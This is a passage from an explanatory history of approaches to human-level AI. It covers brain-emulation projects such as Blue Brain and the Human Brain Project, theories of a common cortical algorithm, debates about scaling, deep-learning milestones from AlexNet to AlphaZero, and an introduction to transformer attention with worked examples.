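| 6 | Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The level 4 figure seems to contain an error, since the roadmap's own numbers multiply to 10¹⁹, but a factor of ten moves the date by only four to six years. A budget of a billion dollars brings the dates forward by 19 years for ordinary computers and 11 for supercomputers. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough.

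These are the earliest dates that computing would allow, and they assume that scanning and translation will be finished by then. The roadmap gives a reason to doubt this assumption. Games and business pay for faster computers, but hardly anyone outside brain research needs to slice and image whole brains or to infer a neuron's behaviour from its picture. Sandberg and Bostrom called these areas the hardest to forecast.

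They proposed to start with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, then move to an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a person. At the insect stage, researchers could train an animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation still had the trained response. In 2008 they saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate. For machine intelligence, the emulation would only have to reproduce what people in general can do and learn, without preserving anybody's memories. The roadmap treats this as an easier target than copying an individual.

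### Blue Brain and the "cat-scale" model

The largest of these projects was the Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), launched with IBM in 2005. It first aimed to model a neocortical column, a small cylinder of tissue running through all the layers of a rat's cortex. Kruglinski (2005), in *Big Blue to Build a Brain*, estimated that a column contained about 10,000 cells. IBM's machine would use 8,000 processors, nearly one for each neuron, and Taipei Times (2005) reported that the team expected the work to take two to three years. Markram (2006), in *The blue brain project*, argued that neuroscientists had gathered enough data over a century to begin building accurate models from first principles.

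Blue Brain worked at about level 5. Its program divides each neuron's branches into short compartments and computes the currents in each compartment. According to the Blue Brain Project's *FAQ*, simulating one neuron takes about 20,000 equations, which the computer updates for every fortieth of a millisecond of brain activity. Simulating 10,000 neurons for one second of brain activity therefore takes about 8 trillion equation updates.

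In November 2009 IBM announced that Dharmendra Modha's team had run a brain model with 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex contains. *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter* (Modha, 2009) presented the model at a supercomputing conference, where it won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing. Markram wrote angrily to IBM's chief technical officer, calling the work a "hoax" and a "scam". According to Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation* (2009), he said that it did not reach the level of an ant's brain.

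The two teams were counting different things. In Modha's model, each neuron was a single point with a simple rule for firing, and the program assigned connections statistically. The size and the engineering were real, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) makes fairly clear by describing the claim as one about numbers of neurons and synapses. But the term "cat-scale" suggested that the model could do what a cat does. Markram was right to object, although he was careless with promises himself. Scientific American quoted him as announcing earlier in 2009 that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years".

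### The Human Brain Project

Markram took that promise to the European Union, which was looking for two ten-year research programmes to fund at about €1 billion each. Scientific American's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* described a plan to combine all existing knowledge of the human brain, from ion channels to conscious decisions. The models were also meant to help doctors and lead to new kinds of computer. The European Commission chose the project in January 2013, and EPFL's *The Human Brain Project Wins Top European Science Funding* gave its estimated cost as €1.19 billion.

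The project ran into trouble within a year. In spring 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee decided to drop the part that studied cognition, and its 18 laboratories left. More than 150 neuroscientists then signed an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They wrote that the project was "not on course", that its approach was too narrow and that its management was neither open nor flexible. They asked for an independent review and, failing that, for the money to go to ordinary grants. They also pledged to stay out of its partner projects. The pledge seriously threatened the project's funding, because the Commission was paying only about half of the billion and the rest depended on scientists bringing in money from elsewhere.

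By September the letter had about 750 signatures, including that of Gilles Laurent. He and Frégnac, who had himself joined the project, set out the scientific case against it in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (Frégnac and Laurent, 2014). They objected that nobody had a detailed map of the brain's connections to guide such a large model, and that the model had no biological hypothesis to test. Supporters answered that biologists had also attacked the Human Genome Project before it succeeded. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had a well-defined goal and faced mostly technological problems, and that neither was true of the Human Brain Project.

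The complaint about hypotheses matters most to people who want to explain the brain, which an emulation would not have to do. But the missing map is a problem for everyone, because a program cannot reproduce wiring that nobody has measured or found a way to infer.

### A third of a cubic millimetre of rat

Markram's team thought that they could infer it. In February 2015 the Human Brain Project's board replaced the three-person committee, and that October Blue Brain published the result of ten years' work on rat cortex. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, built the model in four main steps:

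1. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of brain from two-week-old rats, and traced the full shapes of 1,009.
2. They sorted the cells into 55 types by shape, and into 207 by shape and electrical behaviour together.
3. They filled a virtual block of 0.29 cubic millimetres with about 31,000 neurons, using varied copies of the traced cells at the densities found in each layer.
4. A program located the points where branches touched, and kept only as many as measurements of real neurons allowed.

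The last step left about 8 million connections with 37 million synapses, or between four and five synapses per connection. The wiring is a statistical estimate of what such a piece of cortex might contain, and none of its synapses was observed in a rat.

The team fitted the model to single cells and synapses, and did not adjust it afterwards to make the whole network behave realistically. It still reproduced a range of published experiments. Its neurons fired together in waves or separately, and the transition between the two was sharp and depended on conditions such as the level of calcium around the cells. Some neurons mostly fired in step with their neighbours and others fired largely independently, as physiologists had also found in living animals. These results are good evidence that a level 5 model can get the collective behaviour of a small piece of tissue roughly right from its parts,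 but weaker evidence that the model's wiring is correct, because many different circuits could produce the same averages.

The block also had no body to control, and its synapses could not change lastingly, so it could not learn. It lacked input from other parts of the brain, which accounts for most of a real neuron's synapses. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* used a later version with 211,712 neurons and replaced the missing signals with random input to every cell.

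Blue Brain's team eventually tested its method of inferring wiring against wiring that others had imaged. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026) built a larger model of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, and compared its connections with electron microscope data. The shapes and positions of the cells were enough to predict where one class of inhibitory neuron makes its synapses. Two other classes were more selective in their targets, so the team had to add rules for them. Inference can therefore replace some measurement, but researchers still have to image real wiring to find out which rules are missing.

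### How the two projects ended

The Human Brain Project closed in September 2023 without a model of the human brain. It had received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The money paid for maps of about 200 brain regions, the EBRAINS collection of data and software, and a 356-patient trial of personalised brain models that might help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures. Frégnac's verdict was "I see bits of the brain". An expert panel appointed by the Commission reached a strongly positive conclusion, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, but it was judging ten years of neuroscience, much of which had little to do with the original promise.

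The project should not count as a failed test of emulation, because it spread its money more widely across neuroscience after its leadership changed. Blue Brain Project staff maintain that nobody has yet begun a project to simulate the human brain. The promise to simulate a human brain within ten years did fail, and critics had said in 2014 that the data for it did not exist.

Blue Brain carried on separately with about $22 million a year from the Swiss government. It aimed to produce a first draft of a whole mouse brain by around 2024, with about 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses. The project closed at the end of 2024. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes detailed models of most parts of the mouse brain and simplified models of the less familiar parts. The models represent an average mouse, not a particular animal, and the team did not claim that they behave like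 a mouse.

### One method for the whole cortex

The second plan avoids this labour if the cortex uses the same method everywhere. Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, discovered in the 1950s that neurons stacked above one another in a cat's cortex tend to respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. Areas of neocortex that deal with vision, touch and movement look very similar under a microscope, and in a 1978 essay he suggested that they might therefore all perform the same operation. On this view, an area is visual only because signals from the eyes reach it. Anyone who discovered the operation could then apply it to any kind of input.

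The best-known evidence came from ferrets, which are born with very immature brains. In the late 1980s Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT operated on newborn ferrets. They removed some of the usual targets of the nerves from the eye and cut off the normal input to the auditory part of the thalamus, a relay station on the way to the cortex. Nerve fibres from the eye grew into the vacant auditory relay, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex. When the animals grew up, neurons there responded to light. Many responded most strongly to edges at a particular angle, like the cells Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats, and together the neurons formed a map of the visual field.

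In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur published a later experiment that tested whether the ferrets could use these signals to see. The team rewired only one side of each brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, showing the light only in the part of the visual field that the normal side of the brain received. The team then moved the light to the part that only the rewired side received. The ferrets went to the spout for light, so they apparently treated the signal as something seen rather than heard.

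This strongly suggests that input shapes what a piece of cortex does, but it does not show that every area works identically. The rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones, and the map of preferred angles in their auditory cortex was less orderly. The experiment also involved only vision and hearing, so it provides little evidence about planning or language. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued in 2005 that even the column might have no function. Some squirrel monkeys have columns that each favour one eye, and others lack them, with no obvious difference in how well they see.

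### Hawkins and Kurzweil

Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot pocket computer, took Mountcastle's proposal as the starting point for *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee. Hawkins thought that the common operation was remembering sequences and predicting what comes next. In his model, the cortex is a hierarchy. Low regions deal with quickly changing details, such as the notes of a song, and higher ones with things that last longer, such as the song itself. A high region that has recognised the song sends the lower ones a prediction of the next note. If the prediction is right, little needs to go back up, but if it is wrong, the unexpected input is passed upward until it reaches a region that can interpret it.

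Hawkins gives the example of a front door whose handle someone has moved slightly. You would notice at once, even though you had never consciously thought about where the handle was, so your brain must have been predicting its position. The example is persuasive evidence that the brain makes predictions, but it doesn't show which algorithm the brain uses, since many kinds of program predict. In 2005 Hawkins co-founded Numenta to develop software based on the theory. By 2014 the company was selling a program that looked for unusual patterns in data from computer servers, which was useful but a long way from general intelligence.

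In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed that the neocortex consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers of roughly 100 neurons each. In his model, some recognise the strokes of a letter, others recognise letters from strokes, and others recognise words from letters. Each recogniser gives its inputs different weights and fires if enough of the pattern is present. Higher-level recognisers also send signals down to lower-level ones. After A, P, P and L, the recogniser for "APPLE" makes the one for E more sensitive, so that it fires even if the E is smudged.

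Kurzweil argued that the brain is itself a very large pattern recognition system. If he was right, pattern recognition and whole-brain modelling would lead to the same program. He recommended building it from hierarchical hidden Markov models, statistical programs that infer a hidden sequence, such as words, from an observed one, such as sounds. His companies had used similar methods successfully for one task, speech recognition. As evidence that the brain works this way, he cited a finding from Markram's laboratory that neurons in rat cortex form closely connected groups of a few dozen. But such a group need not be a pattern recogniser, and nobody had observed one learning to recognise a letter.

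### The complexity brake

A year before the book appeared, Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had attacked the optimism behind it in *Technology Review*. Allen had paid for a large brain-mapping institute in Seattle and had seen how the work went. They argued that faster computers would also need the right software, and that writing it would require a scientific understanding of the mind. What they called the complexity brake slows progress toward that understanding, because the more closely scientists study a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more elaborate their theories have to become. A computer's memory contains billions of identical transistors, but in the brain, they wrote, evolution and experience have refined each structure separately. They doubted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2045, Kurzweil's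 date for a much greater transformation.

Kurzweil replied a week later with a calculation. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters. Each pair can be one of four, which takes two bits, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or about 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and he estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, with perhaps half of those describing the brain. A brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so the genome cannot specify each one. It must contain rules that build the same kinds of circuit repeatedly, and learning must supply the rest. On software, Kurzweil cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

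The calculation refutes the idea that evolution designed every circuit individually, but it is less useful for estimating how long it will take to find the rules. The biologist PZ Myers had objected to an earlier version of the argument in 2010, pointing out that genes build a brain only through long chains of interaction between proteins, cells and their surroundings. A short set of instructions can be extremely hard to understand if the process that carries them out is complicated. The planning problem is also a poor guide, because its programmers knew exactly what counted as a solution.

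Kurzweil's reply also supports the second plan much more than the first. If most of the detail in an adult brain comes from growth and learning, a program with the right learning rule can acquire its own detail from examples, but anyone copying an adult brain still has to measure all of that detail.

### Which route would arrive first

The economist Robin Hanson nevertheless thought the measuring would be finished first. In a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, he compared the brain to a large old program that nobody understands. A programmer who wants to run it on a new computer could work out what it does and rewrite it, but it is often easier to write an emulator for the old machine and run the program unchanged. Hanson argued that people might likewise copy a brain by understanding only its cells, long before they could write an equally capable mind themselves.

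Hanson's other reason was that AI progress seemed slow. In August 2012, a few weeks before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, he reported having asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. They usually answered 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. The sample was small and informal, and the estimate assumes that progress continues at a steady rate.

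Bostrom compared the routes again in *Superintelligence* (2014). He agreed that emulation depends less on theoretical insight and more on better equipment, so there is a strong case that it will eventually succeed. For the same reason, there should be warning before it arrives. He was confident that it would not arrive within about fifteen years, because several of the necessary technologies did not yet exist. He could not rule out AI arriving that soon, because a single unexpected idea might be enough, although he thought this unlikely in the near future. He still expected AI to arrive first, even if emulation advanced quickly, because researchers who had copied only part of a brain might learn enough from it to build an intelligent program before they could copy the rest.

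## 2012 to 2019: Deep learning and the case for steady improvement

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto using convolution and backpropagation, both more than twenty years old. They had far more data and computing power than LeNet-5's builders. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million that people had labelled online. The contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories that included many breeds of dog. A program could give five labels for each test photograph, and its answer was wrong only if none matched. AlexNet got 16.4% of the photographs wrong, or 15.3% with extra training data. The runner-up, which used features designed by people, got 26.2% wrong, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' report.

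AlexNet had eight layers of adjustable weights, five of them convolutional. Training a network with many layers, now known as deep learning, is slow with the smooth units of the 1980s because backpropagation multiplies the slopes along each path. The slope of *σ* is never more than ¼, so seven hidden layers can shrink the signal reaching the first by a factor of 4⁷, or 16,384, unless large weights make up for it. AlexNet's units instead output max(0, *z*), which has a slope of 1 whenever the unit is active.

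The network had about 60 million weights, or 50 for every training photograph, so it could easily have memorised its examples. To prevent this, the team cropped and mirrored each photograph in up to 2,048 ways. At each training step they also switched off a random half of the units in two layers, so that the network could not depend on particular combinations of units. Training took five to six days on two video-game graphics cards, which can do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. The team expected results to improve simply with faster processors and larger datasets.

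Later contests bore this out, at least for processors. By 2013 most teams were using deep convolutional networks, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) follows the winning error down to 2017, when the organisers retired the contest:

| Year | Winner | Photographs labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, with hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox, with hand-designed features | 25.8% |
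| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

The training photographs stayed much the same, so most of the improvement after 2012 came from larger and better-designed networks, such as ResNet, which had 152 layers. The usual figure for human error is about 5%, but it comes from a single volunteer who practised on the categories and then labelled 1,500 photographs. Another volunteer, who had practised less, got 12% wrong.

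There was some evidence that gains carry over to other tasks, which the contest itself could not test. In 2014 Ali Sharif Razavian and colleagues in Stockholm took a network trained on ImageNet, kept its weights fixed and fed the activity of its inner units to a simple linear classifier. This matched or beat most specially designed systems at tasks such as telling bird species apart. All of these tasks involved photographs, so the result shows transfer only between similar tasks.

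### Learning from the score

An image classifier needs a correct answer for every example. A game supplies only a score, which may arrive long after the move that earned it. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a convolutional network on seven games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The network's input was the last four screens, reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels. For each joystick action it output a number, *Q*, which predicts the total future reward if the player takes that action and then plays as well as possible. Later rewards count for less, by a factor *γ* at each step. Correct predictions would on average satisfy

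*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. Training treats the right-hand side as the correct answer. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and the network predicts 2.0 for moving left. The move scores nothing, and the best prediction in the next situation is 3.0. The target is then 0 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7, the error is (2.0 − 2.7)² = 0.49, and gradient descent raises the prediction. Over many updates, credit for a point spreads back to the moves that led to it.

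Training can become unstable because the targets depend on the network's own estimates. To make it more stable, the team stored the most recent million frames and trained on random samples from them. The program also chose moves at random, all the time at first and a tenth of the time later, because it could not learn the value of moves it never tried.

The program averaged 168 points at Breakout, where an expert human player scored 31, and it also beat the human at Pong and Enduro. At Q\*bert it scored 1,952 to the human's 18,900, and at Seaquest 1,705 to 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed such failures to the need for a strategy over long stretches of time. In 2015 the team published a larger test in *Nature*, in which the program reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games. It scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must climb, jump and avoid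 a skull before earning any points, because random play almost never gets that far. In 2020 a later program succeeded at all 57 games in the standard set, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

The team used the same design and nearly all the same settings for every game, but trained a new network for each one. The results therefore showed that one learning method can acquire many skills separately, which is a weaker result than a single program having all of them.

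### Go, chess and shogi

A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used two kinds of network to make the search manageable. AlphaGo's policy network gives each move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few moves. Its value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program does not need to play every line to the end.

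The team first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games. It predicted the human's move 57.0% of the time on games kept out of training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. They then had it play against earlier versions of itself and used reinforcement learning to make winning moves more likely. The resulting network, using no search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move.

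The value network was harder to train. When the team trained it on complete human games, its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share a result, so the network had memorised the games. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the error rose to 0.226 on the training positions but fell to 0.234 on new ones.

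To choose a move, AlphaGo looks ahead through thousands of possible continuations. For each move it records the average result so far, *Q*, and the number of visits, *N*, and it next explores the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*/(1 + *N*)

where *P* is the policy network's probability and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and two moves have the same average result, but *P* is 0.5 for one and 0.1 for the other. The search begins with the likelier move. After five visits, that move's bonus has dropped to 0.083, and the search tries the other. A promising move gets attention early, but it has to keep producing good results. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

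AlphaZero did without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from random weights and the rules. A single network outputs both the move probabilities **p** and the expected result *v*. The search uses them to produce better move probabilities, **π**, and the game ends with a result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

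(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

plus a small term that discourages large weights. If the search gives a move 80% of its visits and the network had given it a probability of 30%, training raises the 30%. The improved network guides a better search, which in turn supplies better examples.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, although it needed 5,000 specialised processors to generate its training games. Chess players complained about the conditions of the first match, which gave both programs a fixed minute per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a fuller test in *AlphaZero*, with three hours per side in each game. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its network made up for a search a thousand times slower. It also beat the best programs at shogi,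 or Japanese chess, and at Go.

AlphaZero is better evidence for a general learning method than Deep Blue was, since hardly anything in it is specific to chess. But the team again trained a separate network for each game, and all three have exact rules, no hidden information and an undisputed result. A program can practise them millions of times at no risk, which is rarely possible in medicine or business. Silver and colleagues described AI systems of the time as "often failing when presented with even slightly modified tasks".

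### A few algorithms and a great deal of computing

In *Machine intelligence*, written some months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman (2015) suggested that creativity and human intelligence might emerge from "a small number of algorithms operating with a lot of compute power". The essay was mainly a warning about the dangers of machine intelligence. Altman drew partly on neuroscience, writing that many respected researchers believed the neocortex effectively used one algorithm (Mountcastle's idea), and that human brains look much like those of chimpanzees but have very different abilities. He had also been surprised by how well neural networks captioned photographs and learned video games.

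Altman's essay infers a possibility, and the evidence is about strong enough to support it. The experiments on rewired ferrets support the idea of a common method, but only for sight and hearing. The comparison with chimpanzees is a single case with several possible explanations, since human brains are about three times as large and human children also inherit a language and a culture. Altman also hedged, calling learning without labelled answers a weak point and writing that researchers might be one algorithm away or "completely off track".

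A year later Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project put a similar idea to the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone* (Marblestone and Karnofsky, 2016), Karnofsky called it "not necessarily true, but possible", and thought it was consistent with the state of neuroscience. That year Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed a more complicated idea, that the brain may learn by something like gradient descent but pursue different goals in different areas and at different ages. If so, engineers who found the learning algorithm would still have to find the goals.

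Even if the brain has a simple algorithm, engineers still have to find it. Altman suggested estimating the date from the computing needed to simulate 100 trillion synapses with neurons that fire five times a second. This works out to 5 × 10¹⁴ signals a second, or about a two-thousandth of the computing that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap allowed for spiking neurons. But Allen and Greaves's objection to Kurzweil applies here too, because a fast enough computer would still need the right software.

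### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, based his argument on history instead. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods which make use of more computing have beaten built-in human knowledge "by a large margin". His explanation is that the price of computing falls exponentially. Researchers who write their own knowledge into a program see an improvement within the length of a project, but the improvement levels off, and the complicated program is then harder to speed up with more computing. Search and learning keep getting better as computing gets cheaper. Sutton gave four cases:

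- In chess, Deep Blue's massive search beat programs built on an understanding of the game.
- In Go, search and self-play succeeded after decades of work on human strategy.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat knowledge of words and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later beat those methods.
- In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features such as edge detectors.

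Sutton's four cases over several decades are a real pattern, but they are not fully independent, because deep learning on graphics processors accounts for most of the recent progress in three of them. Sutton also chose fields in which the general method had already succeeded. A fair count would include failed attempts to scale up a general method, such as perceptrons, which failed in the 1960s because there was no way to train hidden layers. All four fields also have a clear measure of success. The economist Brad DeLong raised this kind of doubt when he reposted the essay, asking for what range of problems the lesson holds (DeLong, 2025, *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*).

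The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week that people were still part of the process. Designers had built an assumption into convolutional networks, and people had labelled all the training pictures. Sutton briefly concedes the point about convolution in his essay. Brooks's objection does not rule out a weaker form of the lesson, that designers do better to build in a few broad assumptions than many detailed ones.

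The lesson also covers only which methods win at a given task, and doesn't establish that winning at one task after another leads to general intelligence. Sutton supports that further step with a separate claim that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so a program must discover them for itself. This claim counts against symbolic AI but not against whole-brain modelling, which would copy the contents without anyone having to write them down.

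### What the critics predicted

Most of the period's critics thought that pattern recognition lacked some particular ingredient, and few wanted to emulate a brain instead. Their claims about what was missing are useful because they could be checked against later results.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in late 2013 that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel it. Such pictures became known as adversarial examples. The same altered picture often fooled other networks too, so the fault was not specific to one set of weights. A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy explained that many tiny changes to the inputs can add up to a large effect. A unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, and a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If a typical weight has a size of 0.01 and every input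 changes by 0.007 in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the sum by about 0.03. In their best-known example, a change of this kind made a network switch its label for a picture from "panda" to "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence.

This implies that higher accuracy on ordinary tests will not by itself remove the weakness. A 2022 result supports the prediction. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by steering the game into a rare kind of position that KataGo misjudged. Amateurs could beat this opponent. However, a system can have such blind spots and still be very capable, just as people are subject to optical illusions, so this is a stronger argument about reliability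 than about whether the route can reach general intelligence.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman compared how much practice people and programs need. The Atari-playing program had trained on about 38 days of play per game, while the human tester had practised for two hours. People could also change their goal at once if asked to lose as quickly as possible or to finish with a score as close as possible to 300, whereas the program would need retraining. Lake and his co-authors argued that people build causal models, which are mental accounts of how the things they see are produced, and reuse the parts. Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum had already written a program that represented a handwritten letter as a series of pen strokes. After seeing one example each of 20 unfamiliar letters, it matched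 new copies with an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people and 8.0% for the better of two deep networks.

They predicted that programs would need such models to learn as quickly as people. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero achieved a median score above the human level on 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play at each, which closed the gap in practice time. The prediction was half right, because EfficientZero does plan with a model of the game, but it learns that model by training a neural network, with no built-in ideas about objects or physics.

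In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus listed ten problems, including the need for huge amounts of data and poor transfer to altered tasks. His underlying complaint was that networks do well between their training examples but badly beyond them. In a simple demonstration he had used since the 1990s, a network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, so the last digit is always 0. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights on the last digit never change. Given 1111, the network typically answers 1110, whereas a person would see that the rule is to copy.

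Marcus asked whether deep learning was approaching a wall, and concluded that it would have to be combined with other techniques, particularly symbol manipulation. From 2020, researchers measured scaling laws in which text-prediction errors kept falling as spending rose, which counts against an early wall. The claim about examples beyond the training set is harder to test, because a large enough training set leaves few questions clearly outside it.

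Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, said in 2018 that deep learning's achievements amounted to "just curve fitting". A proof supports his point. Suppose a barometer reads low on exactly the days when there is a storm. The records would look the same if low readings caused storms, if storms caused low readings, or if air pressure caused both. All three explanations allow equally good forecasts from the barometer, but they imply different results if someone pushes the needle down by hand. More records of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right, however large the network. Pearl therefore predicted that programs trained only on observations would fail at questions about interventions and about what would have happened if things had been different.

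The proof applies to a learner that only observes and has no other knowledge of causes. The Atari program chose its own actions and received data on the results, so its data included interventions. Text also contains reports of experiments and statements about causes, so a program might learn the answers from it without doing the experiments. A proper test of Pearl's prediction therefore needs causal questions whose answers nobody has written down.

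François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected to the way everyone was keeping score. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weighting terms, his formula is the average over many tasks of

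generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not supply. Prior knowledge is the amount of relevant information the system started with, and experience is the amount it received while learning. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. The one that needs experience of 0.4 scores 1, and the one that needs 4.9 scores 0.1. No one can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest possible program for each task, which no general method can find.

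General intelligence includes coping with unfamiliar tasks, for which there may be few examples. Chollet's measure therefore covers something that a list of skills leaves out, even if a patient does not care how many examples a diagnostic program needed.

As a practical substitute for the formula, Chollet made 1,000 puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later called ARC-AGI. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that nobody could train on them. He thought no existing method, including deep learning, could solve many of them. A network's success on the private puzzles through larger-scale training alone would be strong evidence against him, but weaker evidence if its developers had first trained it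 on thousands of similar puzzles.

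## 2020 to 2024: Predicting text at ever larger scale

AlexNet learned from photographs that people had labelled, and AlphaZero needed games with exact rules. A language model needs only text, because it learns by predicting each word from the words before it, and the text itself contains the correct answer. Text also covers far more subjects than photographs or board games do, so it was a good way to test whether improvement at one task spreads to others. In 2020 OpenAI published formulas for how a language model's error falls as the model grows. It then published GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than any model it had used to find the formulas.

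### How a transformer predicts the next word

GPT-3 is a transformer, a kind of network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Most earlier language models went through a text one word at a time and kept a running summary, so training was slow and details from far back tended to get lost. In training, a transformer handles all the words of a passage at once, which suits graphics processors. It works in five steps:

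1. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or parts of words. OpenAI's 2020 models used 50,257 different tokens, and an English word took 1.4 of them on average.
2. The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that training has set. It adds numbers for the token's position, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens.
3. An operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector.
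4. Ordinary units, like those of older networks, process each vector separately. Steps 3 and 4 make up a layer, and GPT-3 has 96 layers.
5. The last vector gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the network converts the scores into probabilities.

For attention, the network multiplies each token's vector by three tables of weights. The results are a query, a key and a value. The formula is

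Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row, and *d* is the length of a key. *QK*ᵀ measures how well each query matches each key. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. Each token may use only itself and earlier tokens, since the later ones include the token being predicted.

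In the phrase "steep river bank", the word "bank" could mean a lender. Suppose that *d* is 4, the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 1) and the key for "river" is (1, 3, 2, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives "river" a score of 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 6. Suppose the keys for "steep" and "bank" give scores of 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 turns the scores for the three words, in order, into 1, 3 and 0, and softmax turns those into shares of 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042. The network then adds a mixture of the three words' values to the vector for "bank". Because 84% of that mixture is the value of "river", later layers can treat "bank" as part of a landscape. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand, because backpropagation sets the three tables along with all the other weights.

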